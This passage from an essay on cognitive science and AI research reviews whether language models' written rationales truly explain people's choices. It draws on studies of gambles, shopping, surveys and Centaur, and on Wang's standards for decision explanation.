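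When the model was trained on random percentages, it had nothing to learn, so the best strategy was to answer 50% every time, which earns a reward of 0.75 on average. The content of the text then had no effect on the reward, and the text became gibberish. This counts against the suspicion that the model would produce a smooth psychological story for any data. But the text doesn't always become gibberish when the reasons are detached from the predictions. In the failed early runs on human data, the model also answered 50% every time, yet its texts remained sensible calculations of expected value.

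### Is the prompt to blame?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the explanations adapt to the structure of the data. They think the leftover reasons may come from the prompt, which still asked a "psychological theorist" about people even when the choices followed a formula. That is plausible, because a theorist told that people are choosing between gambles has good reason to mention risk aversion. The researchers could test this by repeating the runs with a prompt that asks only for the percentages produced by an unknown rule.

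However, the model had the same prompt when it trained on real choices. If the wording makes it cite risk aversion where there is none, some of the 5,210 mentions of risk aversion in the main experiment could also come from the wording, though with real people nobody can tell how many.

Because expected value and risk aversion dominate the explanations, the researchers suggest that theorists should pay more attention to rational accounts of choice and less to the long catalog of biases. The counts are weak support for that. The untrained model already cited expected value often. The low count for complexity aversion, 11 mentions, doesn't show that people are comfortable with complicated gambles, since the method underreported complexity even when it was the only thing that mattered.

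Comparing training runs is more informative than comparing counts within one run, because the runs use the same model and prompt and differ only in their data. Complexity aversion ranked 31st after training on human choices and about 6th after training on invented choices. This is some evidence that complexity aversion matters less to real people than to the invented people, though it doesn't show how much it matters.

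Wang lists recovering a known rule as one of the tests that could support a claim to explain decisions. On this evidence, the reward-trained model partly passes. Its explanations moved toward the true rule in both cases where a true rule existed, but they kept false reasons alongside it. A reader who didn't already know the rule could not have told the true reasons from the false ones.

### Percentages of a crowd

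Even an explanation with no false reasons would have limited meaning here, because the data don't include individual choices and different mixes of reasons can produce the same percentage. If 71% of people choose Option B, all of them might be comparing average payoffs. Or only 42% of people might be doing so while the other 58% pick at random, and half of those pick B, which also gives 71%. An explanation describing either group would earn the same reward.

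The model's explanations usually combine several considerations, such as a higher average payoff that attracts people and a risk that puts some of them off. This could describe a mixture of people or two feelings in each person. The reward doesn't distinguish between these readings. Data on the same people across many gambles would help, because someone who always wants the sure thing will choose more consistently than someone who picks at random.

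### Only the theories it already had

The method also depends on what the original model tends to write. The researchers repeated the main experiment with a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. When trained to predict directly, Gemma did almost as well as Qwen, with an error of 0.0162, so it could learn the pattern in the data. But it couldn't reach that pattern through its own written reasoning when trained with the reward. Its error was then 0.0526, and its texts rarely or never compared expected values.

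This fits what Zhu and colleagues call the elicitation hypothesis, that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to produce things it could already produce. Their example is a language model trained only on text from before Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory, the best-known account of how people depart from expected value. Reinforcement learning on choices between gambles would probably not lead that model to discover the theory. Instead, it would reward whichever older idea predicted best, and the resulting explanations could predict choices accurately and sound plausible but still be wrong. The researchers do think a model might apply an idea it already knows from physics or computer science to human choices.

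In the earlier notation, this is the case where p is zero or close to it. Complexity aversion is an example with a small p. The model could produce this explanation but rarely did, and training on data where complexity aversion was the only cause of the choices moved it only partway up the list.

### Centaur, which predicts without giving reasons

The researchers wanted to improve on models that predict people's choices well but don't explain them. Their main example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Thomas Griffiths and Robert Wilson worked on both projects. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Given what a participant has seen and done so far, it predicts the next choice. On participants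 it had not trained on, Centaur beat specialized psychological models in all but one of the experiments used for the comparison.

A dispute followed over what Centaur had learned. Xie and Zhu, who also led the gambles study, found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025) that much of its advantage over specialized models came from patterns in the sequence of a person's earlier choices. It could beat those models even without any description of the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2026), Liu and Ding replaced the instructions for four tasks with an instruction to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted the participants' actual choices better than the specialized models on all four tasks. It did better still with the original instructions, so it used them to some extent.

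One could defend Centaur on the second result, since it is meant to predict people and those people had never received that instruction. The first result is more serious because a model that predicts your next choice by continuing the pattern of your last ten may be right without representing anything you were considering.

Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this much more widely in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained smaller models on the same data and removed parts of the transcripts in 27 experiments. The table shows how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained.

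| What the models could read | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the task instructions | 84% |
| Minimal instructions, with vague phrases such as "a shape" in place of what participants saw and were told | −12% |
| Minimal instructions and the participant's earlier choices | −26% |

The negative numbers mean the models did worse than guessing. About three-quarters of the total loss came from hiding what participants saw and the feedback they received. So the shortcut Xie and Zhu found exists in some tasks, but it doesn't explain the general success of models trained this way. The gambles model can't have used it, because it predicts each problem separately and is never given an earlier choice.

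A model can use the right information without explaining the choice. Oh and Gobet write that their models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". They recommend using the models to estimate how predictable people are in an experiment, so that psychologists can see how much a theory has left to account for. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that nobody had put Centaur through severe tests, and that it behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that, on one well-known learning task, other language models could fit people's choices about as well as Centaur when given only information about how the task works. If systems with such different training fit equally well, the fit can't show that one of them chooses the way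 people do.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues argue in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that Centaur could learn almost any regular pattern, including impossible ones, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. A theory of memory rules that pattern out, and so it risks being wrong. The same objection applies to the gambles model. It learned to predict people who care only about averages and people who care only about the number of outcomes, so its success with real people doesn't support any particular account of them. Any support has to come from the content of its explanations. That content changed with the data, which counts in the model's favor, but the change was incomplete.

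### Turning an explanation into a rule

Binz and colleagues also tried a different way of getting explanations from a language model. They used an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each one positively. The experts' reliability ranged from 60% to 90%. The researchers showed the choices to DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to explain them. One explanation that caught their attention was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie.

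This is an outcome-conditioned rationale, and it sounds convincing. Some researchers have stopped at judging how such rationales sound. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a study of trust games that assessed models' rationales by whether they expressed beliefs and intentions consistent with the models' decisions. Binz and colleagues instead turned the explanation into a formal rule and measured how well it fit, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). This is the formula quoted earlier from Hitchcock and Sober's argument, multiplied by −2, so lower is better. The rule scored 181.7, which was better than the three strategies in the original study but far worse than Centaur's 72.5.

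They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, but one of those ratings came from a more reliable expert. For example, some people preferred a product that the 90% and 60% experts liked to one that every expert except the 90% one liked. Reliability evidently mattered even without a tie. The researchers replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the score improved to 71.7, as good as Centaur's.

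The written explanation named two things that probably do matter to people but was wrong about how they combine. A reader could hardly have noticed the mistake in the text, and a reward for correct predictions might not have removed it, because the rule was right about many of the choices. The mistake became visible once the explanation was used to make an exact prediction for every pair of products, and a better predictor showed which of its errors were avoidable.

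The revised rule could still be lucky. The researchers scored it on the same experiment that had prompted the revision, and a weighted average of two habits can closely resemble a single habit of weighing each expert by reliability. But the rule predicts a definite choice for any new set of ratings, so another experiment could prove it wrong. The explanation "People are often risk averse" is much harder to refute, because it is compatible with almost any percentage the gambles model might predict.

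## Comparing model explanations with the reasons people give

A researcher can ask each person why they chose Option B, but can't ask a crowd why 71% of it did. Looking at individuals also reveals mistakes that don't show up in a percentage. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models playing survey respondents with 843 real Americans. It measured how much further homeowners' support for affordable housing falls than renters' when a proposed project is an eighth of a mile from home instead of two miles. The gap was 0.285 points on a four-point scale among people and 0.242 for one of the models, Qwen 2.5 14B. But Qwen's gap was too small for Republicans and too large for Independents, and within a group its answers typically had only about a tenth of the variance of people's answers.

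A model can therefore match an average while misrepresenting the individuals in it. Researchers usually check whether a model has an individual's reasons right by comparing its explanation with the reasons that person gives.

### Reasons for buying a sunscreen

Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, showed 94 women in India descriptions of three sunscreens: a herbal one for 499 rupees, a dermatologist's for 699 and a Korean one for 1,299. Each woman rated from 1 to 5 how likely she was to buy each product, then rated how believable and how different it seemed, and then wrote why. Language models that were not given the ratings checked each written answer for seven kinds of reason, such as price, trust in the claims and how the product feels in daily use, and marked each kind as counting for the product (+1), against it (−1) or absent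 (0). An advertised feature counted only if the woman gave it as a reason.

Pandey and Jajoo then fitted a regression to predict the ratings from facts about the women, their sunscreen habits and the products. For women left out of the fitting, its predictions were off by 0.863 points on average. Adding the women's reasons cut the error to 0.625.

Next, a model from the GPT-5 family tried to supply the reasons from the same facts, without seeing what a woman had written or how she had rated the product. The researchers tested it on 30 difficult cases, using the same regression:

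| Reasons used in the regression | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.278 |
| None | 1.760 |
| Women's reasons, shuffled between cases | 1.853 |
| Written by the model | 2.276 |

The model's reasons made predictions substantially worse, given that someone who answered 3 every time on the 1-to-5 scale could never miss by more than 2 points. Pandey and Jajoo call the common failure "concept echoing", in which the model repeats a product's selling points even when the person rejects them. For example, one woman doubted that plant ingredients could protect her skin, but a model that echoes the advertisement would list those ingredients as a reason to buy.

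The model also named roughly three times as many kinds of reason as the women did. It included 62.5% of the kinds they gave, but only 21% of those it named matched theirs. These extra reasons probably caused some of the error, because the regression was trained on data from women who gave few reasons each. The model might do better on easier cases, and the study was small, with 94 people rating one type of product.

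The women's own reasons also had an advantage over the model's, whether or not they were true, because each woman wrote them after giving her rating, which the model didn't know. Someone who has just rated a product 1 out of 5 will list objections, so the plus and minus signs roughly reveal the rating even if those objections didn't produce it. Pandey and Jajoo left out reasons that merely restated an intention to buy, and they don't claim to show what caused the ratings. But adding the women's reasons would have reduced the error to some extent even if many of the women had made them up on the spot.

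Asking for reasons before the rating would avoid this problem, but it might change the rating. When Cai and colleagues had three models explain before choosing, 20.6% to 35.3% of the answers differed from those the models gave without explaining. Some would have differed anyway, because a model's answers vary from run to run.

### When the model knows the answer too

A fairer comparison would tell the model the answer as well. Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds*. They showed GPT-4 eight answers that a person had given in American opinion surveys, along with some demographic facts, and asked for "a reasonable explanation that the person would provide" for each one. GPT-4 then used the answers and explanations to predict how the same person had answered ten other questions. This is a more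 demanding test than checking whether an explanation predicts the choice it explains, because GPT-4 had not been shown those ten answers.

The researchers tried five styles of rationale, four of them guided by a psychological theory. The table shows the reason given in each style for one man's dissatisfaction with his job, and how accurate the predictions were across 750 people.

| Style | Why the man is dissatisfied | Accuracy |
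|---|---|---|
| No theory | He feels he could have achieved more. | 53.71% |
| Life experiences | Paperwork keeps him from the people he wants to help. | 54.12% |
| Personality traits | He is outgoing and wants more social contact. | 53.59% |
| Basic values | The job gives him little sense of achievement or independence. | 53.45% |
| Beliefs about the world | He wants novelty, and the job is monotonous. | 54.43% |
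| No rationales | | 49.63% |

The man could have felt all of these things at once. But the five styles gave people quite different reasons, and their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, so the improvement seems unlikely to have depended on finding each person's actual reason. The prompt for the second style encouraged GPT-4 to fill in details, and GPT-4 made up a career in social work for the man.

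The size of the improvement also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The 49.63% accuracy without rationales comes from a prompt that described the person in the third person. When the prompt told GPT-4 that it was the person, accuracy was 32.05% without rationales and 54.43% with rationales in the best style. With the third-person prompt, rationales in that style added only 0.8 to 1.5 points. GPT-4 often declined to express opinions, so part of the benefit may have come from getting it to answer in character.

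In a smaller experiment, 100 people answered 30 of the survey questions and explained their first nine answers in their own words. GPT-4 then predicted their other 21 answers with 48.52% accuracy when given their own reasons, 46.71% when given the best style of model-written reasons, and 39.42% when given no reasons. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, though people's own reasons did beat the other four styles. People's own reasons probably contain information that an outsider can't infer from their answers, but it improves predictions of their other answers only slightly.

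Some of the individual explanations show what GPT-4 misses as an outsider. One person thought modern medical treatment was worth its cost, and explained that Garrison Keillor, a radio host they loved, had received a new heart valve and gone on entertaining them for another 20 years. GPT-4 attributed the same opinion to a belief in a safe, cooperative world. On the use of animals in research, however, the person and GPT-4 gave much the same reason, that the benefit to people outweighs the harm. Joshi and colleagues give examples of both kinds but don't report how common each is. They caution that a rationale may be plausible without being the person's own.

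### Simulated shoppers

Researchers can ask online shoppers for their reasons almost as they act. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *OPeRA*, recorded 51 people shopping on Amazon over four weeks. After certain kinds of action, a browser plugin had an 8% chance of asking the shopper to explain the action. This is a good way to ask by Ericsson and Simon's standard. The full dataset had 28,904 actions and 604 explanations, and cleaning left 5,856 actions and 207 explanations. The paper presents the data as a way to test whether models can predict both shoppers' actions and their rationales, but its experiments score only the predicted actions.

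Two projects have since trained models to explain and predict a shopper's next step. In *Shop-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with about 52,000 shopping sessions that had no explanations. They showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet what each shopper had done and had it write a rationale, then trained a small Qwen model to imitate both the rationales and the actions. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for confidence in its own rationale and for predicting the right action, with partial credit for partly correct predictions.

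Certainty here means that the model gave high probability to a few next tokens instead of spreading it evenly. A stock sentence such as "I want to see more details about this product" could score well for any shopper. Zhang and colleagues used this measure because they had no true rationales to compare with, and because shoppers' own reports may leave out unconscious influences. The worry about self-reports is fair, but the model's certainty contains no information about the shopper either. Rewarding certainty also made little difference to accuracy, since the model got 27.72% of actions exactly right with this part of the reward and 26.93% without it.

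About 80% of those correct predictions were of shoppers leaving the site. Claude's instructions had already given a reason for leaving, which was that the shopper hadn't found anything they wanted. The explanation would have been the same for a shopper who left because the doorbell rang, and the model would still have been rewarded for predicting that they left.

*Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used the 5,856 cleaned actions from *OPeRA*. Shoppers had explained only 3.5% of them, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, again knowing the action, wrote the missing rationales. The model was rewarded only for predicting the correct action and following the output format. The full system predicted 39.58% of actions exactly. Removing the description of each shopper lowered this to 37.80%, and removing the rationales as well lowered it to 34.15%.

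The rationales therefore helped the model predict, but neither project compared its model's rationales with shoppers' own. The 207 explanations in *OPeRA* would have allowed at least a small comparison.

### Whether stated reasons can serve as the standard

Suppose somebody did make that comparison and found that the model's rationales usually matched. The case for then trusting the model runs roughly as follows:

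1. People have reasons for their choices and know what they are.
2. They report these reasons sincerely and fully enough for a comparison.
3. A model that could not identify people's reasons would be unlikely to match their reports.
4. So if a model's rationales usually match people's reports, it can probably explain the choices of other people, whom nobody has asked.

People often know why they made a choice if they had the reason in mind as they chose, but they may not have had a reason. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the ratings developers collect don't reflect a settled preference. They draw on decades of research showing that people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

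In one collection of chatbot ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that the person had no real preference in 57% of the cases and had constructed one at the time in 32%. These percentages apply only to cases selected for inconsistency. The collection had 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges in which the same person rated both, and about 80% of these pairs received scores less than 15 points apart. The researchers also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

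People can act on a reason even when they have no settled preference. One annotator rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54. The answer may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A rationale that praised its balance could then be faithful to the first rating but not the second. With the greeting, the person may have had no reason, in which case a match between their explanation and the model's would show only that both can produce a comment about "Hello".

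Most people probably don't lie about their reasons, although a homeowner who is worried about property values may prefer to talk about traffic. Incomplete reports are a more common problem. In the study by Joshi and colleagues, one person who thought medical treatments often create as many problems as they solve gave the reason "Over priced medical care", which may or may not have been the whole reason. Researchers can't reliably screen out bad reports by looking for signs of carelessness. Wu found that when annotators didn't notice their answers had been swapped, their justifications for the swapped answers were indistinguishable in length and timing from those for their real choices.

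A researcher could instead show people the model's rationale and ask whether it is right. This would help with reasons that people forgot to mention, but reading the rationale can change their minds. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, had GPT-4o argue for or against answers to 100 commonsense questions, and collected 3,000 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how plausible people found the answers. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was the bedroom, and GPT-4o argued against it by saying that many people share their bedrooms.

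On the two sets of questions, arguments against correct answers lowered those answers' average ratings by 1.39 and 1.08 points, compared with ratings from an earlier study that gave no arguments. Arguments for wrong answers raised the wrong answers' ratings by 0.47 and 0.45 points. Even arguments for correct answers lowered their ratings slightly, perhaps because calling an obvious answer merely "plausible" made people doubt it.

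These questions weren't about people's own reasons, and people may be harder to sway about those. But a short argument affected their answers even though they know what a bedroom is like. If Dana had clicked the first reply out of habit and then read that peroxide might bleach her tablecloth, she could easily agree that this had been her concern. The experiments on choice blindness make this more plausible. Her agreement would then show that the rationale was convincing, not that it was faithful.

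The weakest premise is that a match is unlikely unless the model can identify people's reasons. Joshi and colleagues say their method relies on *folk psychology*, the everyday theory people use to explain one another's behavior. They expect a language model to have absorbed it from novels, biographies and social media. If people also use this theory to explain their own behavior, as Nisbett and Wilson think, the model's explanation can match a person's even if neither identifies the reason for the choice.

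The opinions about animal research and medical treatment fit this pattern. Almost anyone who defends animal research will mention the benefit to people, so GPT-4 could match that reason without any information about the individual. It couldn't have predicted the story about Garrison Keillor, which is much better evidence of what that person had in mind. Matching therefore favors models that give the usual reasons, and when a person's reasons are unusual, the mismatch will look like the model's failure.

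### What a match is worth

Suppose 100 people pick Reply A. Sixty click it because it comes first but sincerely say that it was clearer. The other 40 know their reasons and report them. Fifteen of these picked it because it was clearer, and 25 had other reasons, as Dana did. A model that always writes "Reply A is clearer" matches 75 reports but is right about only 15 people. A model that gives everyone's real reason matches only 40 reports. A developer who compared the two models by how often they matched people's reports would choose the less accurate one.

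When a rationale matches a person's report, both are true or both are false. In this example, only 15 of the 75 people who said that the reply was clearer were right, so only 20% of the first model's matching rationales are faithful. The agreement would make both the rationale and the report more credible if the model had reached its answer independently, but if the model and the person both relied on folk psychology, the rationale is only as credible as the person's report was by itself.

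A match is therefore the strongest evidence of faithfulness when the person's report is credible and hard to guess. If Dana says that she had salt but no peroxide, and the model has independently written the same thing, the rationale is very probably faithful to her. The model may still have guessed, so one such match is weak evidence of how well it would explain other people's choices. A long run of matches would be good evidence that the model can identify people's reasons if those reasons were varied and unusual. If the matches were all on "clear and easy to follow", the model would also have to do better than an outsider who gave the usual reason every time.

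How much a person's disagreement counts against the model's explanation also depends on what she is in a position to know. A woman who says she distrusts plant ingredients is reporting her own opinion, so an explanation that they attracted her is almost certainly wrong. But if Dana denies that she picked Reply A because it came first, her denial is hardly evidence against that explanation, since the stocking shoppers also denied the effect of position.

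## Tests that can tell a faithful explanation from a lucky one

A researcher who doubts Dana's account can swap the two replies, or record what people read before they click. Psychologists have used both methods to test theories that already predicted choices well. One dispute, about a rule for choosing between gambles, shows that such evidence can add a lot but can be hard to interpret.

### A rule that predicted most choices

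Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic* (2006), proposed that people choose between gambles without calculating averages. When neither gamble can lose money and each has at most two possible payoffs, their rule has three steps:

1. Compare the smallest amount each gamble can pay. If the two differ by at least a tenth of the largest amount on offer (rounded to a number such as 10, 20 or 50), take the gamble with the higher minimum.
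2. Otherwise, compare the chances of ending up with those smallest amounts. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher maximum.

In the earlier choice between a certain $27 and a gamble that pays $25 with a probability of 90% and $92 with a probability of 10%, the minimum payoffs differ by only $2. That is below the threshold of $10 (a tenth of $92, rounded), so the first step doesn't settle the choice. The chance of getting the minimum is 100% for the certain option and 90% for the gamble, which is just enough of a difference for the second step to favor the gamble. Comparing average payoffs also favors the gamble, so the two accounts predict the same choice even though they disagree about how people reach it.

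The rule matched the majority's choice in 87% of 260 problems from four earlier collections. Three more complicated theories, which combine every payoff with its probability, matched 69% to 79%. The rule had no numbers that researchers could adjust to fit the data. It did much worse when one gamble was far better on average, and Brandstätter and colleagues restrict it to difficult choices.

The rule was meant to describe how people choose, so it also predicts that they will take longer when they need more steps. In an experiment with 121 students choosing between gambles with two payoffs, the median time was 9.3 seconds when the first step was enough and 10.1 seconds when the choice required all three. This supports the rule, but not very strongly, because gambles with very different minimums may be easier to choose between whatever method people use.

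### The order in which people looked

A person who follows the rule should compare the two minimums and then the two chances, while a person who calculates averages should move back and forth between each payoff and its probability. A program called Mouselab can show which pattern people follow, because it hides every payoff and probability behind a box on the screen and records which boxes people open, and in what order.

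Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, checked the rule against records of this kind. The rule captured some of the variation in how much attention people paid to payoffs. But it didn't account for how often people moved between a payoff and its probability, and the researchers concluded that it missed major features of the data. Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, later counted 28 tests in that study. Of these, 11 went in the direction the rule predicts, 3 went in the opposite direction, and 14 were not statistically significant.

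The researchers who proposed the rule replied in a 2008 *Postscript*. They agreed that the movements between payoffs and probabilities were a more important test than the others, but disputed how to interpret them. People have to read a problem before they can apply any rule to it. Reading one gamble and then the other produces exactly these movements, and Mouselab doesn't show when people stop reading and start choosing.

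They also objected to a ratio that Johnson and colleagues had used to summarize three older studies. The ratio divides the number of movements between payoffs and their probabilities by the number of like-with-like movements, and Johnson and colleagues took values above 1 as evidence against the rule. People who calculate averages should have a ratio of 4, and people who compare like with like should have a ratio of 0.5. If half the people do each, their average ratio is 2.25, so the defenders argued that any value below 2.25 is consistent with most people comparing like with like. That is correct if a researcher calculates each person's ratio and then averages them. If the researcher adds up everyone's movements first, an even split gives six movements between payoffs and probabilities for every five like-with-like movements. That is a ratio of 1.2, which is close to the original cutoff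 of 1.

Pachur and colleagues, who included all three of the rule's authors, then ran their own Mouselab experiment, in which forty students made 24 difficult choices. The table shows each kind of movement as a share of the students' movements between boxes. Both predictions include an initial reading of every box. The ranges cover problems that need one, two or three steps.

| Movement | Rule predicts | Calculating averages predicts | Random clicking | Observed |
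|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between a payoff and its own probability | 42–50% | 57% | 14% | 35–38% |
| Between other items in the same gamble | 20–25% | 29% | 29% | 17–19% |
| Between matching items in the two gambles | 25–33% | 14% | 14% | 23–26% |

The rule came closer than the averaging account in every comparison, but about a fifth of the movements were of kinds that neither account predicts. The rule also predicts that people open more boxes when they need more steps, but they opened slightly fewer. Of ten further comparisons of how often people looked at particular items, three favored the rule, two favored the averaging account and five favored neither. A second experiment suggested that people rely more on the rule for difficult choices and weigh payoffs against probabilities more for easy ones.

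The rule predicted 87% of majority choices but described only part of how people searched for information. In the experiment with 40 students, it predicted on average only 62.6% of each person's choices. Researchers could discover this because the rule specifies what people compare, in what order and when they stop.

### Giving weight to what the judge never saw

Psychologists had met a version of this problem decades earlier, when they tried to describe how clinicians judge patients from test scores. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, did it with a weighted sum:

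judgment = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

The researcher picks the weights that best reproduce the clinician's judgments. Hoffman accepted that a formula describes the mental process if it predicts the judgments well, because by "mental process" he meant only a consistent relationship between information and judgment. By that definition, a formula that predicts perfectly can't be wrong about the process.

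But one of Hoffman's own examples shows why most people would want more from a description. Two scores correlate at 0.707, and the judgments correlate at 0.4 with the first score and at zero with the second. The best-fitting formula then gives the first score a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of −0.566. Hoffman points out that the second score would get this weight even if the judge had never seen it. In that case the formula would still be the best for predicting the judgments, but it would be wrong as a list of what the judge considered.

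Hoffman's solution was to multiply each weight by that score's correlation with the judgments, then divide by the share of the variation in the judgments that the whole formula accounts for. This gives the first score a relative weight of 1 and the second a relative weight of 0, as it should. However, the correction works only if the formula includes the information the judge used. In another of Hoffman's examples, a judge estimates people's intelligence from their high school ratings and ignores their fathers' IQs, which are correlated with the ratings. When the formula includes both, the fathers' IQs get no weight. If a researcher left out the ratings, the formula would give the weight to the fathers' IQs. Similarly, a formula for Dana's choices that included the length of each reply but not the supplies it called for would give the weight to length.

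A weighted sum can also misdescribe how a judge combines the information. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalyzed clinicians' judgments that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. Formulas that factored in how widely a patient's scores were scattered fit the judgments better than the weighted sum did.

### What Wang asks for

Wang applies the same distinction to language models and separates three claims that researchers tend to confuse. *Decision prediction* is the claim that a model captures patterns in people's choices, and accuracy on new choices supports it. *Rationale generation* is the claim that a model writes coherent, psychologically informed accounts of choices, and readers can judge whether it does. *Decision explanation* is the claim that the account identifies what produced or shaped the decision.

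Accurate predictions and convincing reasons don't show that people chose for those reasons. A developer could build one system that predicts choices accurately without any reasons and another that writes a convincing reason for each prediction, with nothing connecting those reasons to the people. Wang allows partial credit when a model suggests a hypothesis worth testing.

Wang thinks researchers who want to claim more than that should say what the explanation is supposed to get right, show that a weaker system could not have produced the same results, use evidence suited to the particular claim, and limit the conclusion to the tasks and people they tested. The paper lists six things an explanation might be supposed to get right, and the table applies them to Dana's choice.

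| Target | A claim of this kind | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Dana cares more about convenience than about removing the whole stain. | Choices that offer more of one and less of the other |
| Rule | She takes the first reply that needs nothing she lacks. | Cases in which similar rules lead to different choices |
| Information used | She went by the ingredients. | Eye movements, or hiding the ingredients |
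| Process | She stopped reading when she found a reply she could use. | Reading order and response time |
| Context | She picked Reply A because it came first. | Swapping the replies |
| Makeup of a population | More users go by supplies than by length. | Many choices by each of many users |

Wang accepts that several of these claims could be true at once, but wants researchers to say how they fit together. Otherwise, a rationale that mentions convenience, ingredients and reply order could count as correct whichever of the three later turned out to matter.

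The paper calls the weaker systems "rationalizers" and describes five. One only predicts. Another predicts and then has a narrator put the prediction into words. A third writes reasons after being shown the choice, as the teacher model in *RationalRewards* does. A fourth repeats familiar psychological terms or published experiments, and a fifth writes whatever a judge will find most plausible. Researchers have to beat only the ones that could have passed their evaluation.

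Wang uses gambles as an example. If a model's explanation is that people mind losses more than gains, researchers could test it by describing the same payoffs as losses in one version and gains in another, or by using pairs of gambles for which minding losses and disliking risk lead to different choices. If the explanation passes, they may conclude that it holds for that kind of choice in that setting, but not that the model can explain decisions in general.

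### Whether the standard asks too much

Wang argues that accurate prediction plus a psychologically plausible rationale is not enough for an explanation, because a predictor paired with something that narrates plausible rationales would also qualify. Wang treats the contrary view as the most serious objection. Wang's argument seems right, and the dispute over the priority heuristic supports it. That rule was both accurate and psychologically plausible when Johnson and colleagues found that it only partly fit how people searched for information.

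Others take the pragmatic view that a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps someone understand or contest a decision. Wang doesn't object to using the word that way, as long as nobody treats the rationale as a scientific finding about why the decision happened. Wang responds similarly to those who think models can already help explain decisions in limited settings, for example by suggesting mechanisms for psychologists to test.

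Another objection is that people's own explanations would often fail the same standard. Wang answers that this is a reason for caution about both, because psychologists already treat people's stated reasons as data that need safeguards. Psychologists do, but most of us accept "I had salt and no peroxide" without asking for an experiment. It is still fair to ask more of a model because, unlike Dana, it was not there when she chose.

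The standard is hard to meet. Seven years after the priority heuristic appeared, an experiment by the researchers who proposed it still gave mixed results, and few written rationales are nearly as precise as that heuristic. The standard is usually impossible to meet for a single stored preference label, because the choice is over and nobody recorded how the person made it. Wang would call the cupboard rationale a hypothesis in that case, and a developer who plans to act on it has good reason to want it tested first.

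The standard may be too lenient because it sets no threshold for success and lets researchers choose the rival explanations. Wang's reason, a fair one, is that no single measure suits every kind of decision. But a researcher who compared the brevity rationale only with one about color could report a clear win and never find out about the supplies.

### Changing what the rationale cites

The most direct test is to change the factor that the rationale gives as the reason and see whether people choose differently. Fiedler (2010), in *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, tested the priority heuristic this way by independently varying the three things it compares. Pachur and colleagues report that people's preferences responded to information they would ignore if they were using the heuristic.

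A change that shouldn't matter can be just as informative. Brandstätter and colleagues describe an experiment by Michael Birnbaum in which people chose an urn and won a prize that depended on the marble drawn from it. Urn A held 85 marbles worth $100 and 15 worth $50. Urn B held 95 worth $100 and 5 worth $7. One version split A's $50 marbles into ten white and five blue, and split B's $100 marbles into two colors as well. In that version, 63% of people chose B. In the other version, marbles with the same prize had the same color, and only 20% chose B. The priority heuristic predicts A both times, because A's worst prize is much better. A researcher who had used only the second version would have counted the result as a success for the heuristic.

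The test might work like this for Dana's choice (the numbers are invented). A researcher gives 5,000 people a blue tablecloth with a wine stain, a box of household supplies and the two replies, and asks which reply they prefer. The standard box contains salt but no peroxide. The researcher randomly assigns 1,000 people to each of five versions of the setup.

| What the researcher changes | Share picking Reply A (invented) |
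|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| The box also contains peroxide and dish soap | 45% |
| Reply A is long and Reply B is short | 62% |
| The tablecloth is white | 69% |
| Reply B comes first | 64% |

With groups of this size, differences under about four points could easily be due to chance. So supplies matter a lot, length and order matter somewhat, and there is no sign that color matters. An outcome filter that used only the first version would have kept the cupboard, brevity and color rationales for all 700 people who picked A.

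The experiment also limits how many of those 700 the cupboard rationale could be true of. The share picking A fell by 25 points when people had both sets of supplies, so at least 25 of every 70 people who picked A, or 36%, would have switched to B. The figure could be as high as 79% if the extra supplies also moved some people from B to A, but that seems unlikely, so it is probably close to 36%. Some of those who wouldn't have switched may still have acted on the supplies, because they could also have had a second reason, brevity, that was enough by itself.

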